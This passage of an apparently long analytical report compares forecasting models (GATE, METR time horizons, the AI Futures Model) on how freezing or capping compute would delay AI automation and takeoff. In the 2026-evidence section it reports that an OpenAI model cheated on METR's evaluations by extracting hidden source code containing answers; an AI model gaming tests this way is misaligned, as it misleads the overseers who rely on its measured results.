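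### How far the 2023 values have aged

All these parameter values date from 2022 and 2023, when annual investment in AI was in the tens of billions of dollars and Davidson expected "wake up" around 2034. He expected the combined growth in the number of chips and computation per dollar to start at about 0.2 OOM a year after that date. Stanford HAI estimates that global AI capacity has actually grown by about 0.5 OOM a year since 2022. Epoch AI's recent best guess is that software improves tenfold (1 OOM) a year, more than seven times Davidson's rate in OOMs.

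These two errors change the estimated effect of a freeze in opposite directions, because a freeze removes more progress when compute is growing faster but doesn't directly affect progress in software. By Davidson's figures, software accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute once the largest run has reached its maximum share of chips and before AI helps. By the newer figures it accounts for about two thirds, so a freeze would remove a smaller share of the growth, unless the faster software progress depends on growth in the compute used for experiments.

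The undated *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly later median date for full automation (2045) and a slightly longer median takeoff (3.6 years) than the 2023 report. Davidson has since returned to the software feedback loop in Forethought's work on software intelligence explosions. Of the simulations published in 2023, the set with lower compute requirements is closer to current expectations. It assumes a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP for full automation and gives a median date of late 2033, with a takeoff of 1.7 years. If the number of chips stopped growing during a takeoff that short, compute would be less than 0.2 OOM lower by its end.

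## Limits on compute investment in the GATE economic model

Davidson's model takes the growth of AI spending as an input, while GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates it. In GATE, each year's investment in AI depends on what that investment will eventually earn, so a limit on spending can change behaviour before the limit takes effect.

The model describes a feedback loop. Investment in chips and research increases the world's stock of effective compute. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. This automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

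### From spending to effective compute

GATE writes effective compute as C = Q × S. S is software efficiency, as before, but Q is the amount of calculation all the world's AI chips can do in a year, not the size of one training run. Q changes according to

change in Q = I × H − 0.3 × Q

I is the value of new chips bought each year, and H is the FLOP per year that a dollar of chips provides. Each year, 30% of the stock wears out. Better chips help only as companies install them, while better software improves the whole stock at once.

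H and S follow the law of software progress introduced earlier, with two changes. The input is research spending in dollars instead of experiment compute, and progress slows to zero as efficiency nears a fixed maximum. The exponent λ is 0.14 for both, so a tenfold cut in research budgets slows progress by 28%. Restricting chips does not directly slow software research, because that research uses no compute in the model.

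Expanding the stock quickly costs extra. The formula for total spending in *GATE* is

total spending = Q/(χaH) × [(1 + a × I × H/Q)^χ − 1]

The exponent χ is 4, and a is two years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory. At high levels of spending, the flow of new chips rises with about the fourth root of the money spent, so spending ten times as much gets chips built only about twice as fast.

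### From effective compute to output

The share of tasks AI can do depends on the largest training run, C_T. With the default values, running a model on 100,000 times as much compute is worth 2.5 OOMs of training, so the measure of capability is C* = C_T × 10^2.5. The automated share f is 10% until C* reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP. It then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of C*, up to 100% at 10^36.5:

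f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C* − 30.6)/5.9

Each order of magnitude adds about 15 percentage points. Full automation takes a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP, if developers use as much running compute as the model allows.

Compute also limits how many AI workers the world can run. Replacing one person takes at least 10^15 effective FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. At the start of 2025, the world's entire stock of compute, about 10^28 FLOP a year, could have run only 10,000 AI workers on the hardest tasks, even if AI had been able to do those tasks.

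Output then depends on capital K and on L, the combined labour of people and AI:

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

The productivity of the rest of the economy, A, stays constant. As in Davidson's model, tasks that only people can do limit L. If AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks, L would be at most 5.8 times as large, or 2.9 times if displaced workers could not move to the other half.

The main default values come from sources of very different quality.

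| Quantity | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation | 10^36.5 FLOP | Cotra's biological anchors |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra |
| Spending on AI compute at the start | $200 billion a year | AI companies' spending in 2024 |
| Chips lost each year | 30% | Failures in one supercomputer, 2012–2019 |
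| Initial improvement in chips per dollar | 27.5% a year | Past trend |
| Initial improvement in software | 70% a year | Studies of image and language models |
| Maximum gain in software efficiency | 10,000-fold | Mostly judgement |

### Investment by a planner who knows the future

Economists often solve such a model by imagining a social planner, a single decision-maker who runs the whole economy for the benefit of a typical household. GATE's planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training and running AI. The planner aims to maximise the value of consumption over time, discounted at 5% a year, and by default knows exactly how automation will unfold.

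Such a planner invests enormous sums well before the returns arrive, because each year sooner that automation comes is worth so much. In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch reported that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time of the announcement. During automation, the world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Even under assumptions that Epoch considered conservative, the world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

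Suppose a government announces that a ceiling on chip spending will apply in five years. In a model with a fixed spending path, spending doesn't change until then. GATE's planner would adjust spending immediately, but could raise or lower it. Chips will be harder to get later, which is a reason to buy more now. Full automation will also come later, which makes chips bought today less valuable. Stockpiling works poorly in GATE because almost half of any stock wears out within two years and rapid expansion is expensive, so spending may fall even before the ceiling applies.

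### Representing a restriction

Epoch's paper suggests capping large training runs or taxing chips as experiments that users could try, but it reports no results from either. A modeller has several ways to represent a limit:

- **Adjustment costs.** Raising χ or a makes rapid expansion more expensive, as slow permits for factories and data centres would. The suggested ranges are 3 to 5 for χ and one to four years for a.
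- **A ceiling on investment.** The planner solves the same problem with an upper limit on annual chip spending.
- **Slower hardware progress.** A lower growth rate for H would represent controls on chipmaking equipment. Halting progress altogether removes about 0.12 OOM a year at first, and only from newly bought chips.
- **A cap on training runs.** This limits automation directly. If the largest run could not exceed 10^30 effective FLOP, AI would never do more than about 39% of tasks. A cap on physical FLOP would be looser, since software could still improve.
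- **Investor uncertainty.** An optional part of the model makes the planner unsure how much of the economy AI can ever automate. The planner learns the answer only as automation passes each possible stopping point.

Of these, Epoch has published a result only for investor uncertainty, which isn't a policy. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) compares the default simulation, GATE A, with a more cautious variant, GATE B, which has three frictions. Investors see a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. Developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, which the model represents by dividing the payoff from research by a "wedge" of 10. Displaced workers never move to other tasks.

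| | GATE A | GATE B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth partway through automation | Can exceed 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated | 12% a year with 40% automated |
| Growth around full automation | Above 30% a year | Above 30% a year |

Potlogea and Ho also tested the investment frictions without the labour friction. The research wedge barely changed AI investment in the first year, but adding uncertainty lowered it from 24% of world output to about 15%. The technology was the same in both cases, and AI could eventually do every task, so doubt about later returns alone removed more than a third of first-year investment. This suggests that an expected restriction could have a similar effect.

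### Effects on the date of automation

The written comparison of GATE A and GATE B covers growth but not the delay to full automation. GATE's equations allow a rough estimate of how a spending ceiling would affect compute. The table shows how long the world's stock of compute would take to grow a thousandfold from the default values for 2025 if annual spending on chips stayed constant and chips improved by 27.5% a year. A stock of that size could complete the training run for full automation within a year if software had also become a thousand times as efficient.

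| Annual spending on chips | Time for compute to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| $20 trillion | 5 years |
| $2 trillion | 10 years |
| $200 billion | 18 years |

Each tenfold cut in spending adds a longer delay than the one before. At $20 trillion a year, most of the money covers the extra cost of expanding so fast, so spending a tenth as much only halves the initial flow of new chips. The shortfall grows over time, until the stock of chips is a tenth of the size it would have been. The delay to automation itself would be shorter than these figures, because software keeps improving in the meantime.

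A complete stop in compute growth would be far more severe. Even if the compute stock stayed at 10^28 FLOP a year, all of it went to training, and software reached its maximum efficiency on the first day, the training run for full automation would take 100 years. After ten years, however, AI could do about 85% of tasks, so the freeze mainly delays automation of the last and hardest ones. The 100-year figure depends on the model's 10,000-fold limit on software improvement, which Epoch calls highly speculative. In its current documentation, Epoch treats any limit from a hundredfold to a trillionfold as plausible.

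### Effects on peak growth

The frictions in GATE B slow the economy partway through automation but do not remove the surge at the end. A binding ceiling on chip spending should also lower the peak, because it limits the number of AI workers.

Once AI can do every task, output cannot grow faster than effective compute for long. With spending held constant, physical compute eventually grows only as fast as chips improve. That rate is 27.5% a year at first and falls as chips approach their physical limit. Output growth well above 30% a year would then have to come from software improvements.

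If compute investment stopped completely, even full automation might change the economy less than the term suggests. With software at its maximum, the existing compute stock could run about 100 million AI workers on the hardest tasks, compared with a human labour force of 3.6 billion. Restricting compute in GATE therefore weakens the economic effect of automation as well as delaying it.

### Modelled and actual investment

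All these effects depend on what people would have spent without the restriction, and GATE's figure for that is far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho report that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion committed to projects such as OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Actual spending in 2025 and 2026 has been in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even $800 billion, four times GATE's figure for 2024, would be about a thirtieth of the model's optimum.

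A ceiling of $2 trillion a year would therefore cut GATE's investment by more than 90% from the first year, though it would not have constrained anyone in the real world in 2025 or 2026. A modeller who ran GATE with and without this ceiling would find a delay of years, but only because the ceiling removed spending that no one had planned.

GATE's default path exaggerates how often a ceiling binds, but it may understate the delay from one strict enough to bind today. In the table, lowering the ceiling from $20 trillion to $2 trillion a year adds about five years of delay, while lowering it from $2 trillion to $200 billion adds about eight. A more useful experiment would first make the model follow actual spending and then lower the ceiling.

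Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that it is unclear why investors spend so much less than is optimal in the model. Full automation would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays for labour each year, so very large investments could be rational. Their possible explanations include uncertainty, the cost of robots for physical work, benefits that go to other companies, and expectations of future regulation or punitive taxes. If investors do expect such policies, current spending already reflects part of their effect, even though governments have not yet adopted them.

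They concluded that the world may be investing too little in AI, but that this has to be weighed against the harm AI development could do. They also took GATE's results as evidence against confident scepticism about very fast growth, but they called the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that investment near the start of a simulation can differ greatly from observed spending, and that the model is better suited to qualitative conclusions than to precise numbers.

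### Reviewers' objections

The economist Ben Golub praised the model in a review published by Epoch AI, but thought it needed taxes and subsidies on investment. He wrote that these would be easy to add and could have large effects on timelines. He also doubted that companies necessarily invest less than the planner would, since they may overspend to secure a monopoly in a market where the winner takes nearly everything.

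Golub's other concern was that the planner ignores the harms of AI, such as weapons, biological hazards and political instability. The default planner already makes the best choice by its own measure, so any binding limit must make the household worse off by that measure. GATE can estimate how much consumption would be lost under a restriction, but not whether the added safety would be worth the loss.

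He also objected to the fixed strength of the bottleneck between human and AI work. AI that begins by helping experienced staff may later replace or supervise them, which would weaken the bottleneck and change how much growth a given amount of compute produces.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was much too slow. He said it made "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring superhuman performance. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median forecast of takeoff. He also noted that GATE has no separate category for experiment compute.

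Greenblatt's two criticisms have opposite implications for a limit on chips. If software research needs experiments, the limit slows software progress too, and GATE understates the delay. If AI can greatly speed up research using existing chips, GATE overstates the delay. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE cannot produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, because software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates.

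The returns to software research are also less settled in GATE than the documentation suggests. Epoch gives them as 1.25, but the exponents in the original paper imply 0.44. Epoch reduced λ because research labour grows less than proportionally with research spending, and left the difficulty exponent unchanged. Epoch says these returns are among the parameters that matter most, along with the compute required for full automation and the range over which automation rises.

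Anyone adding a restriction to GATE also has to check for errors in the solution. The program searches for the best plan by trial and improvement, and for some parameter values it finds a poor one. Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly and see whether a surprising result persists. A delay of a year or two from a mild ceiling would need that check, since the model advances in one-year steps.

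## AI task length under slower compute growth

Software research in GATE uses no compute, but in a November 2025 model by Whitfill and colleagues, experiment compute alone determines how fast software improves. They measure AI progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, AI progress also slows by half.

### How METR measures task length

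METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt each task and record how long the successful attempts take. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time the task takes humans. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

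A horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. Horizons in other fields can differ by orders of magnitude. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares agents with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so a one-month horizon would not mean that AI could do a month of an experienced employee's work.

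METR's original estimate was that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

### From compute to task length

The model assumes that horizon H depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute C and software efficiency S. In the form Whitfill and colleagues arrive at, H is a power of that product:

H = k × (C × S)^γ

The constant k sets the units. The exponent γ (gamma) gives the benefit of more effective compute. Their estimate is 0.454, so ten times the training compute with the same software lengthens the horizon about 2.8 times. Taking growth rates of both sides gives

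growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of S)

By the law of software progress, S eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the research budget, both grow at the same rate as total research compute, and

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Everything before the last term is constant, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

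The model makes horizon a power function of effective compute because both horizon and compute grew at roughly steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the rest of the model, this is possible only if each 1% increase in effective compute lengthened the horizon by the same percentage throughout, which is what defines a power function. Applying this relationship to much larger models is an extrapolation.

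The same equations can represent other restrictions. The table assumes that compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, with λ/β at 0.95 and β at 0.5.

| Restriction | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 7 months |
| Compute growth halved | Doubles every 14 months |
| Compute cut to a tenth, growth then continues | Doubles every 7 months again, with a lasting delay of 1.9 years |
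| Single training runs capped at current size, experiments keep growing | Doubles every 14 months |
| Growth stop | Doubles in about 14 months at first, then ever more slowly |

If compute stops growing, the horizon lengthens about fourfold in five years, compared with almost 400-fold on the old trend. Under the proportional formula alone, the horizon would stop growing immediately, because the formula leaves out the time software takes to adjust. That omission matters little for a mild slowdown but a lot for a freeze. It also affects the tenfold cut, where the delay starts at about one year and rises to 1.9 years as the smaller experiment budget slows software.

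All of these results assume that a developer depends on its own research. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares leading developers with less well-funded ones that share the same improvements in chips and algorithms. The poorer developer follows the leader's horizon trend at a fraction of its speed. If the leader's spending grows 2.2-fold a year and the poorer developer's does not grow, the poorer developer's horizon doubles every 11 months. This estimate uses the paper's rates for chips (1.36-fold a year) and algorithms (2.8-fold) and assumes that speed is proportional to growth in effective compute. If the poorer developer had to find every algorithm with its own compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' equations, the doubling would take 25 months. A restriction on one company or country therefore has much less effect if research results still spread.

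### The test on two model families

If H is a power of effective compute, models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line on a log-log plot of H against compute. The slope should be the same for any set of methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other models' horizons from scores on standard benchmarks.

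A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, accounting for about 91% of the variation left after each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, so the biggest model had less data than ideal for its size. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the amount that a run with the ideal balance of model size and data would need for the same accuracy, R² rose to 0.949.

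The paper does not consider this decisive evidence, because it comes from only two families and the line still shows signs of bending. It also notes that other models could predict the same straight line. The test holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence on the more contentious half of the theory, that software progress depends on experiment compute alone.

The slope gives an estimate of how fast software has been improving, because any horizon growth that does not come from compute must come from software. The estimate is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

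### The forecast under OpenAI's projected spending

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by multiplying projected compute growth by OpenAI's past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. They take spending through 2030 from OpenAI's own projections, reported by The Information in September 2025, and continue the 2029–30 growth rate after that. They also assume that computation per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

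| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown begins. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late. The 80% horizon reaches any given length after the 50% horizon does, so its delays are longer.

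The forecast delay depends heavily on the bend in the Llama and Qwen data. In an appendix, the researchers fit a curve in which the benefit of extra compute shrinks as compute grows. The curve (R² of 0.972) fits the 30 points slightly better than the straight line does, but it raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. They therefore treat the main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns are diminishing.

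Adding human researchers to the model has a much smaller effect. If labour has 67% of the weight in software research and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still matters directly and staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. If compute stopped growing, staff growth at this rate would eventually double the horizon only about every five years. Staff growth might also slow in a downturn, since the same investors pay for researchers and chips.

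The projection of OpenAI's spending is the input most likely to become outdated. If the company plans enough additional spending to keep compute on trend through 2029, the four-year delay for one-month tasks at 50% reliability disappears. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative and provide a web tool for calculating horizons from other compute paths.

### Slower growth without a policy

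Compute growth may slow even if no government intervenes. Epoch AI bases this prediction on lead time, the delay between planning an AI project and deploying the result. Larger projects take longer because a company that needs more chips than it can rent or buy has to wait for new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories.

| Compute investment | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
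| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to commit trillions of dollars before they know whether smaller investments pay off. Epoch expects them to expand in steps and wait for returns after each one. These waits get longer as compute grows, because each tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times.

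In mid-2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch's projection with longer lead times puts it around 2035. One might expect a delay of only two years, since reaching a trillion dollars takes fewer than two tenfold increases, but the added lead times accumulate to about five years.

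The direction of the effect Epoch estimates is more certain than its size. The same essay also gives the increase as eight months per tenfold step, and notes that it could be four. Companies could apply for permits before they have funding, or spend more to build faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Investors might also learn to predict returns from tests instead of waiting for deployment.

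A modeller can measure the effect of restrictions against this slower path as well as the old trend. If Epoch's delayed expansion is spread evenly over ten years, spending grows about 1.5-fold a year. The table combines this growth with a 1.49-fold annual improvement in chip performance per dollar and applies Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule.

| | Old trend | Longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
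| Compute growth without a policy | 3.3-fold a year | 2.3-fold a year |
| Horizon doubling time | 7 months | 10 months |
| Compute growth lost in a growth stop | 0.52 OOM a year | 0.36 OOM a year |
| Delay from a tenfold cut | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |

Capping spending growth at 50% a year would be a substantial restriction if spending otherwise followed the old trend, but would have almost no effect if it followed the slower one. Under the slower trend, stopping growth would also cause a smaller loss, but a one-off cut would cause a longer delay, as in Cotra's model.

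### Evidence from 2026

The forecast's slowdown begins only around 2028, so events in 2026 cannot confirm or refute the predicted delays. They can test the forecast's assumptions, and the assumption of steady horizon growth now looks doubtful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that on Time Horizon 1.1, METR's enlarged set of tasks, the horizon's doubling time was 196 days (95% interval 162 to 223) over 2019–2025 but 131 days (107 to 161) when measured only from 2023. The two intervals do not overlap. Epoch AI found a similar break on three of four capability measures, where models trained to reason at length improve two to three times as fast as others.

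The proportional rule cannot explain this acceleration if compute kept growing at a constant rate. At about the time the acceleration began, developers started using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success and failure on tasks. This change of method may have increased the gain from each unit of compute. Halving compute growth could still halve horizon growth under the new ratio, but the horizon would be growing faster to begin with, so the delays would be shorter.

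Newer measurements also change the projected dates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in early 2026, can complete tasks about 12 hours long at 50% reliability. A one-month task, counted as 160 working hours, is less than four doublings longer. At 131 days per doubling, AI would reach that length in mid-2027, and at 196 days, in early 2028. In both cases, this would happen by about the time compute growth was due to slow, leaving little or none of the four-year delay.

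The starting point for that calculation is very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) also found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how evaluators treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer.

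Growth rates are more robust than individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At seven months per doubling, this would move the projected date of a milestone by about eight months. The doubling time could also be distorted if METR used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

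OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore a few hours at most, well below METR's figure for Opus 4.6. But the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes that progress on real work is keeping pace with METR's trend. It argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

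### What the compute-only assumption rules out

Experiment compute is the model's only input to software research, so the model excludes a software intelligence explosion, milder acceleration from AI assistants, and any chance that AI labour could offset a restriction on chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model would stop being accurate if a software intelligence explosion began.

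METR's investigation at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is evidence against the milder exclusion. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If these estimates are right, AI use was adding about 80% as much progress per year as all sources combined had produced in the earlier period.

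Outsiders cannot check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. METR cautioned that its measure covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that results from public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

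AI still lacks some skills that a fully automated research team would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a November update in which METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The labour appendix indicates how much AI help could change the forecast. If AI made effective research labour grow tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by between a quarter and a third, compared with 45% in the original calculation. That assumes AI labour keeps growing at the same rate when compute slows, although AI labour also needs chips. The compute-only assumption is least secure for the longest tasks, which have the longest forecast delays, because AI that can do a month of research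 unaided is more likely to speed up research itself.

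## Stopping or cutting compute in the AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and updated during 2026, AI that writes code speeds up research only up to a limit. Beyond that limit, progress depends on experiment compute and on how well researchers choose their experiments, so a compute restriction can cause long delays even after AI has taken over the coding. The model gives AI labour a larger role than Whitfill and colleagues do, who leave it out of software research, but a smaller one than Davidson does, who expects it to achieve a great deal with existing chips.

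### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses the model to forecast when AI will reach a series of milestones, three of which are relevant here.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
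| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Takeoff in this section means the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence.

In the model, the date of Automated Coder depends on METR's time horizon. A forecaster specifies how long a task AI must complete at 80% reliability before it can replace all the engineers, and how fast the horizon is growing now. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered the required task length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At a doubling time of four months, the shorter required task length alone makes his date about six months earlier. Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters,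 moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

### What coding labour can and cannot add

Software efficiency S follows the same kind of law as in the earlier models:

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

R is research effort. In the compute-only version it is X^λ, where X is experiment compute, but here it depends on experiment compute, coding labour and research taste. Compute and coding labour together determine how many experiments a company can run. Research taste is the skill of choosing informative experiments and learning from the results, so a team with better taste makes more progress from the same number of experiments.

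Extra compute and extra coders have very different effects:

- Ten times the experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4.
- A hundred times as many human coders working in parallel raises it only about twofold.
- No amount of coding labour, human or AI, can raise it more than 15-fold by itself.

The 15-fold ceiling exists because code is useful for research only if there is compute to run it on. Once AI coders are plentiful, running more of them achieves little. AI can still speed up research by developing better taste, so takeoff continues in the model even when the number of chips does not grow.

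Early AI assistance has a smaller effect in this model than in the group's previous one. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, that is a large part of why the new model's December 2025 forecasts for full coding automation were three to five years later than those of the model behind the group's AI 2027 scenario.

### Freezing compute in 2027 or 2029

In 2026, one of the model's developers ran it with Kokotajlo's parameters and stopped the growth of both experiment and training compute on a chosen date.

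| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Takeoff lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The 2027 freeze delays Automated Coder by about nine years, and the 2029 freeze by only one. The wait for Automated Coder, measured from the date of each freeze, becomes about four times as long with the 2027 freeze and less than twice as long with the 2029 freeze. Superintelligence arrives in 2031 without a freeze, around 2035 with the 2029 freeze, and no earlier than the mid-2040s with the 2027 freeze. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a plan that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

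Both freezes delay takeoff and lengthen it. The developer thought the threefold lengthening under the 2029 freeze was, if anything, slightly too low. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. That help would shorten an unrestricted takeoff but could do much less for a company with fixed compute.

A hand calculation gives roughly the same fourfold slowdown for the 2027 freeze. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year and human labour about twofold. Without advanced AI, the project expects growth to slow by 2030 to about twofold a year for compute and 1.5-fold for labour. At rates in this range, compute multiplies research effort by about 1.4 a year and labour by about 1.15, with a generous allowance for the number of researchers as well as coders. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort, and a freeze would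 leave the remaining 30%.

Software growth also eventually falls to 30% of its normal rate, but this takes years. The developer estimated from a chart that it would average about half its normal rate over the first 12 years, and solving the equation with these numbers gives 49%. If software and training compute normally each supply half the growth in effective compute, a freeze immediately removes training compute's share and, on average over those 12 years, about half of software's. Progress then averages about a quarter of its old speed.

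### Why two years make such a difference

When a company's compute stops growing, the company keeps what it has and loses only later growth, so the effect builds up over time. Suppose compute growth would otherwise slow steadily from threefold a year in 2026 to twofold in 2030. By March 2030, when Automated Coder would have arrived, a company whose compute froze in 2027 has about a seventeenth of the experiment compute it would have had, and one whose compute froze in 2029 has about two fifths.

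The later freeze also leaves less progress to make before Automated Coder. At the normal rate, the milestone is about 1.2 years away at the start of 2029, compared with 3.2 years at the start of 2027. Software keeps improving at close to its old rate for most of the shorter wait, but during the longer one, each year of slower progress delays the milestone into a period when progress is even slower.

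AI's help with research also accounts for some of the difference. The hand calculation leaves out this help and gives a wait of 13 to 14 years after the 2027 freeze, close to the model's 12. For the 2029 freeze, it gives about 3.5 years, compared with 2.2 in the model. Most of that gap is probably because AI systems in 2029 are much nearer to full coding automation and can do more of the remaining work.

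The nine-year delay therefore depends on a baseline in which Automated Coder arrives in 2030. If it would otherwise arrive in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median since April 2026, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come only a year and a half earlier. That is much closer to the 2029 run, so the delay would probably be nearer to one or two years than to nine. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reported team members' medians ranging from 2027 to 2030. If the earliest of these is right, a freeze in 2027 would come too late to delay Automated Coder much, though it could still lengthen the takeoff that follows.

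### Training already done and training still to come

The original AI Futures Model couldn't represent a sudden cut in compute well, a problem that a freeze mostly avoids. Like Davidson's model and GATE, it used the product E = C × S, where C is all the training compute a company has accumulated. A cut reduces how much training a company can do from then on but doesn't undo past training, and the product doesn't properly separate the two.

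A later version of the model corrects this by tracking training as a flow:

increase in E per year = T × S

Effective compute is the running total of T × S, where T is the training compute a company uses per year. A better algorithm makes each FLOP more valuable after the company adopts it, but has no effect on FLOP already spent.

To see the difference, suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute at a software efficiency of 1, so its effective compute is 100. Software efficiency then doubles. The company uses another 100 units, or only 10 if a government has cut its compute to a tenth.

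| Method | Effective compute without the cut | With the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Product, with the cut applied to all training compute | 400 | 40 |
| Product, with the cut applied only to new training | 400 | 220 |
| Flow | 300 | 120 |

The first method overstates the effect of the cut. It lowers effective compute from 100 to 40, as if the company had lost its best model and had to train a replacement on the smaller budget. But the company still has that model, and can train it further and use it for research.

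The second method understates the effect of the cut. The company has done hardly any new training, yet its effective compute more than doubles, because the formula applies the new algorithms to every FLOP the company used before they existed. Over a period too short for C to change much, capability under this method grows at about the rate of software progress, so the cut appears to slow progress by half or less. Under the flow method, effective compute rises by a fifth, because the company benefits from better software only by training with it.

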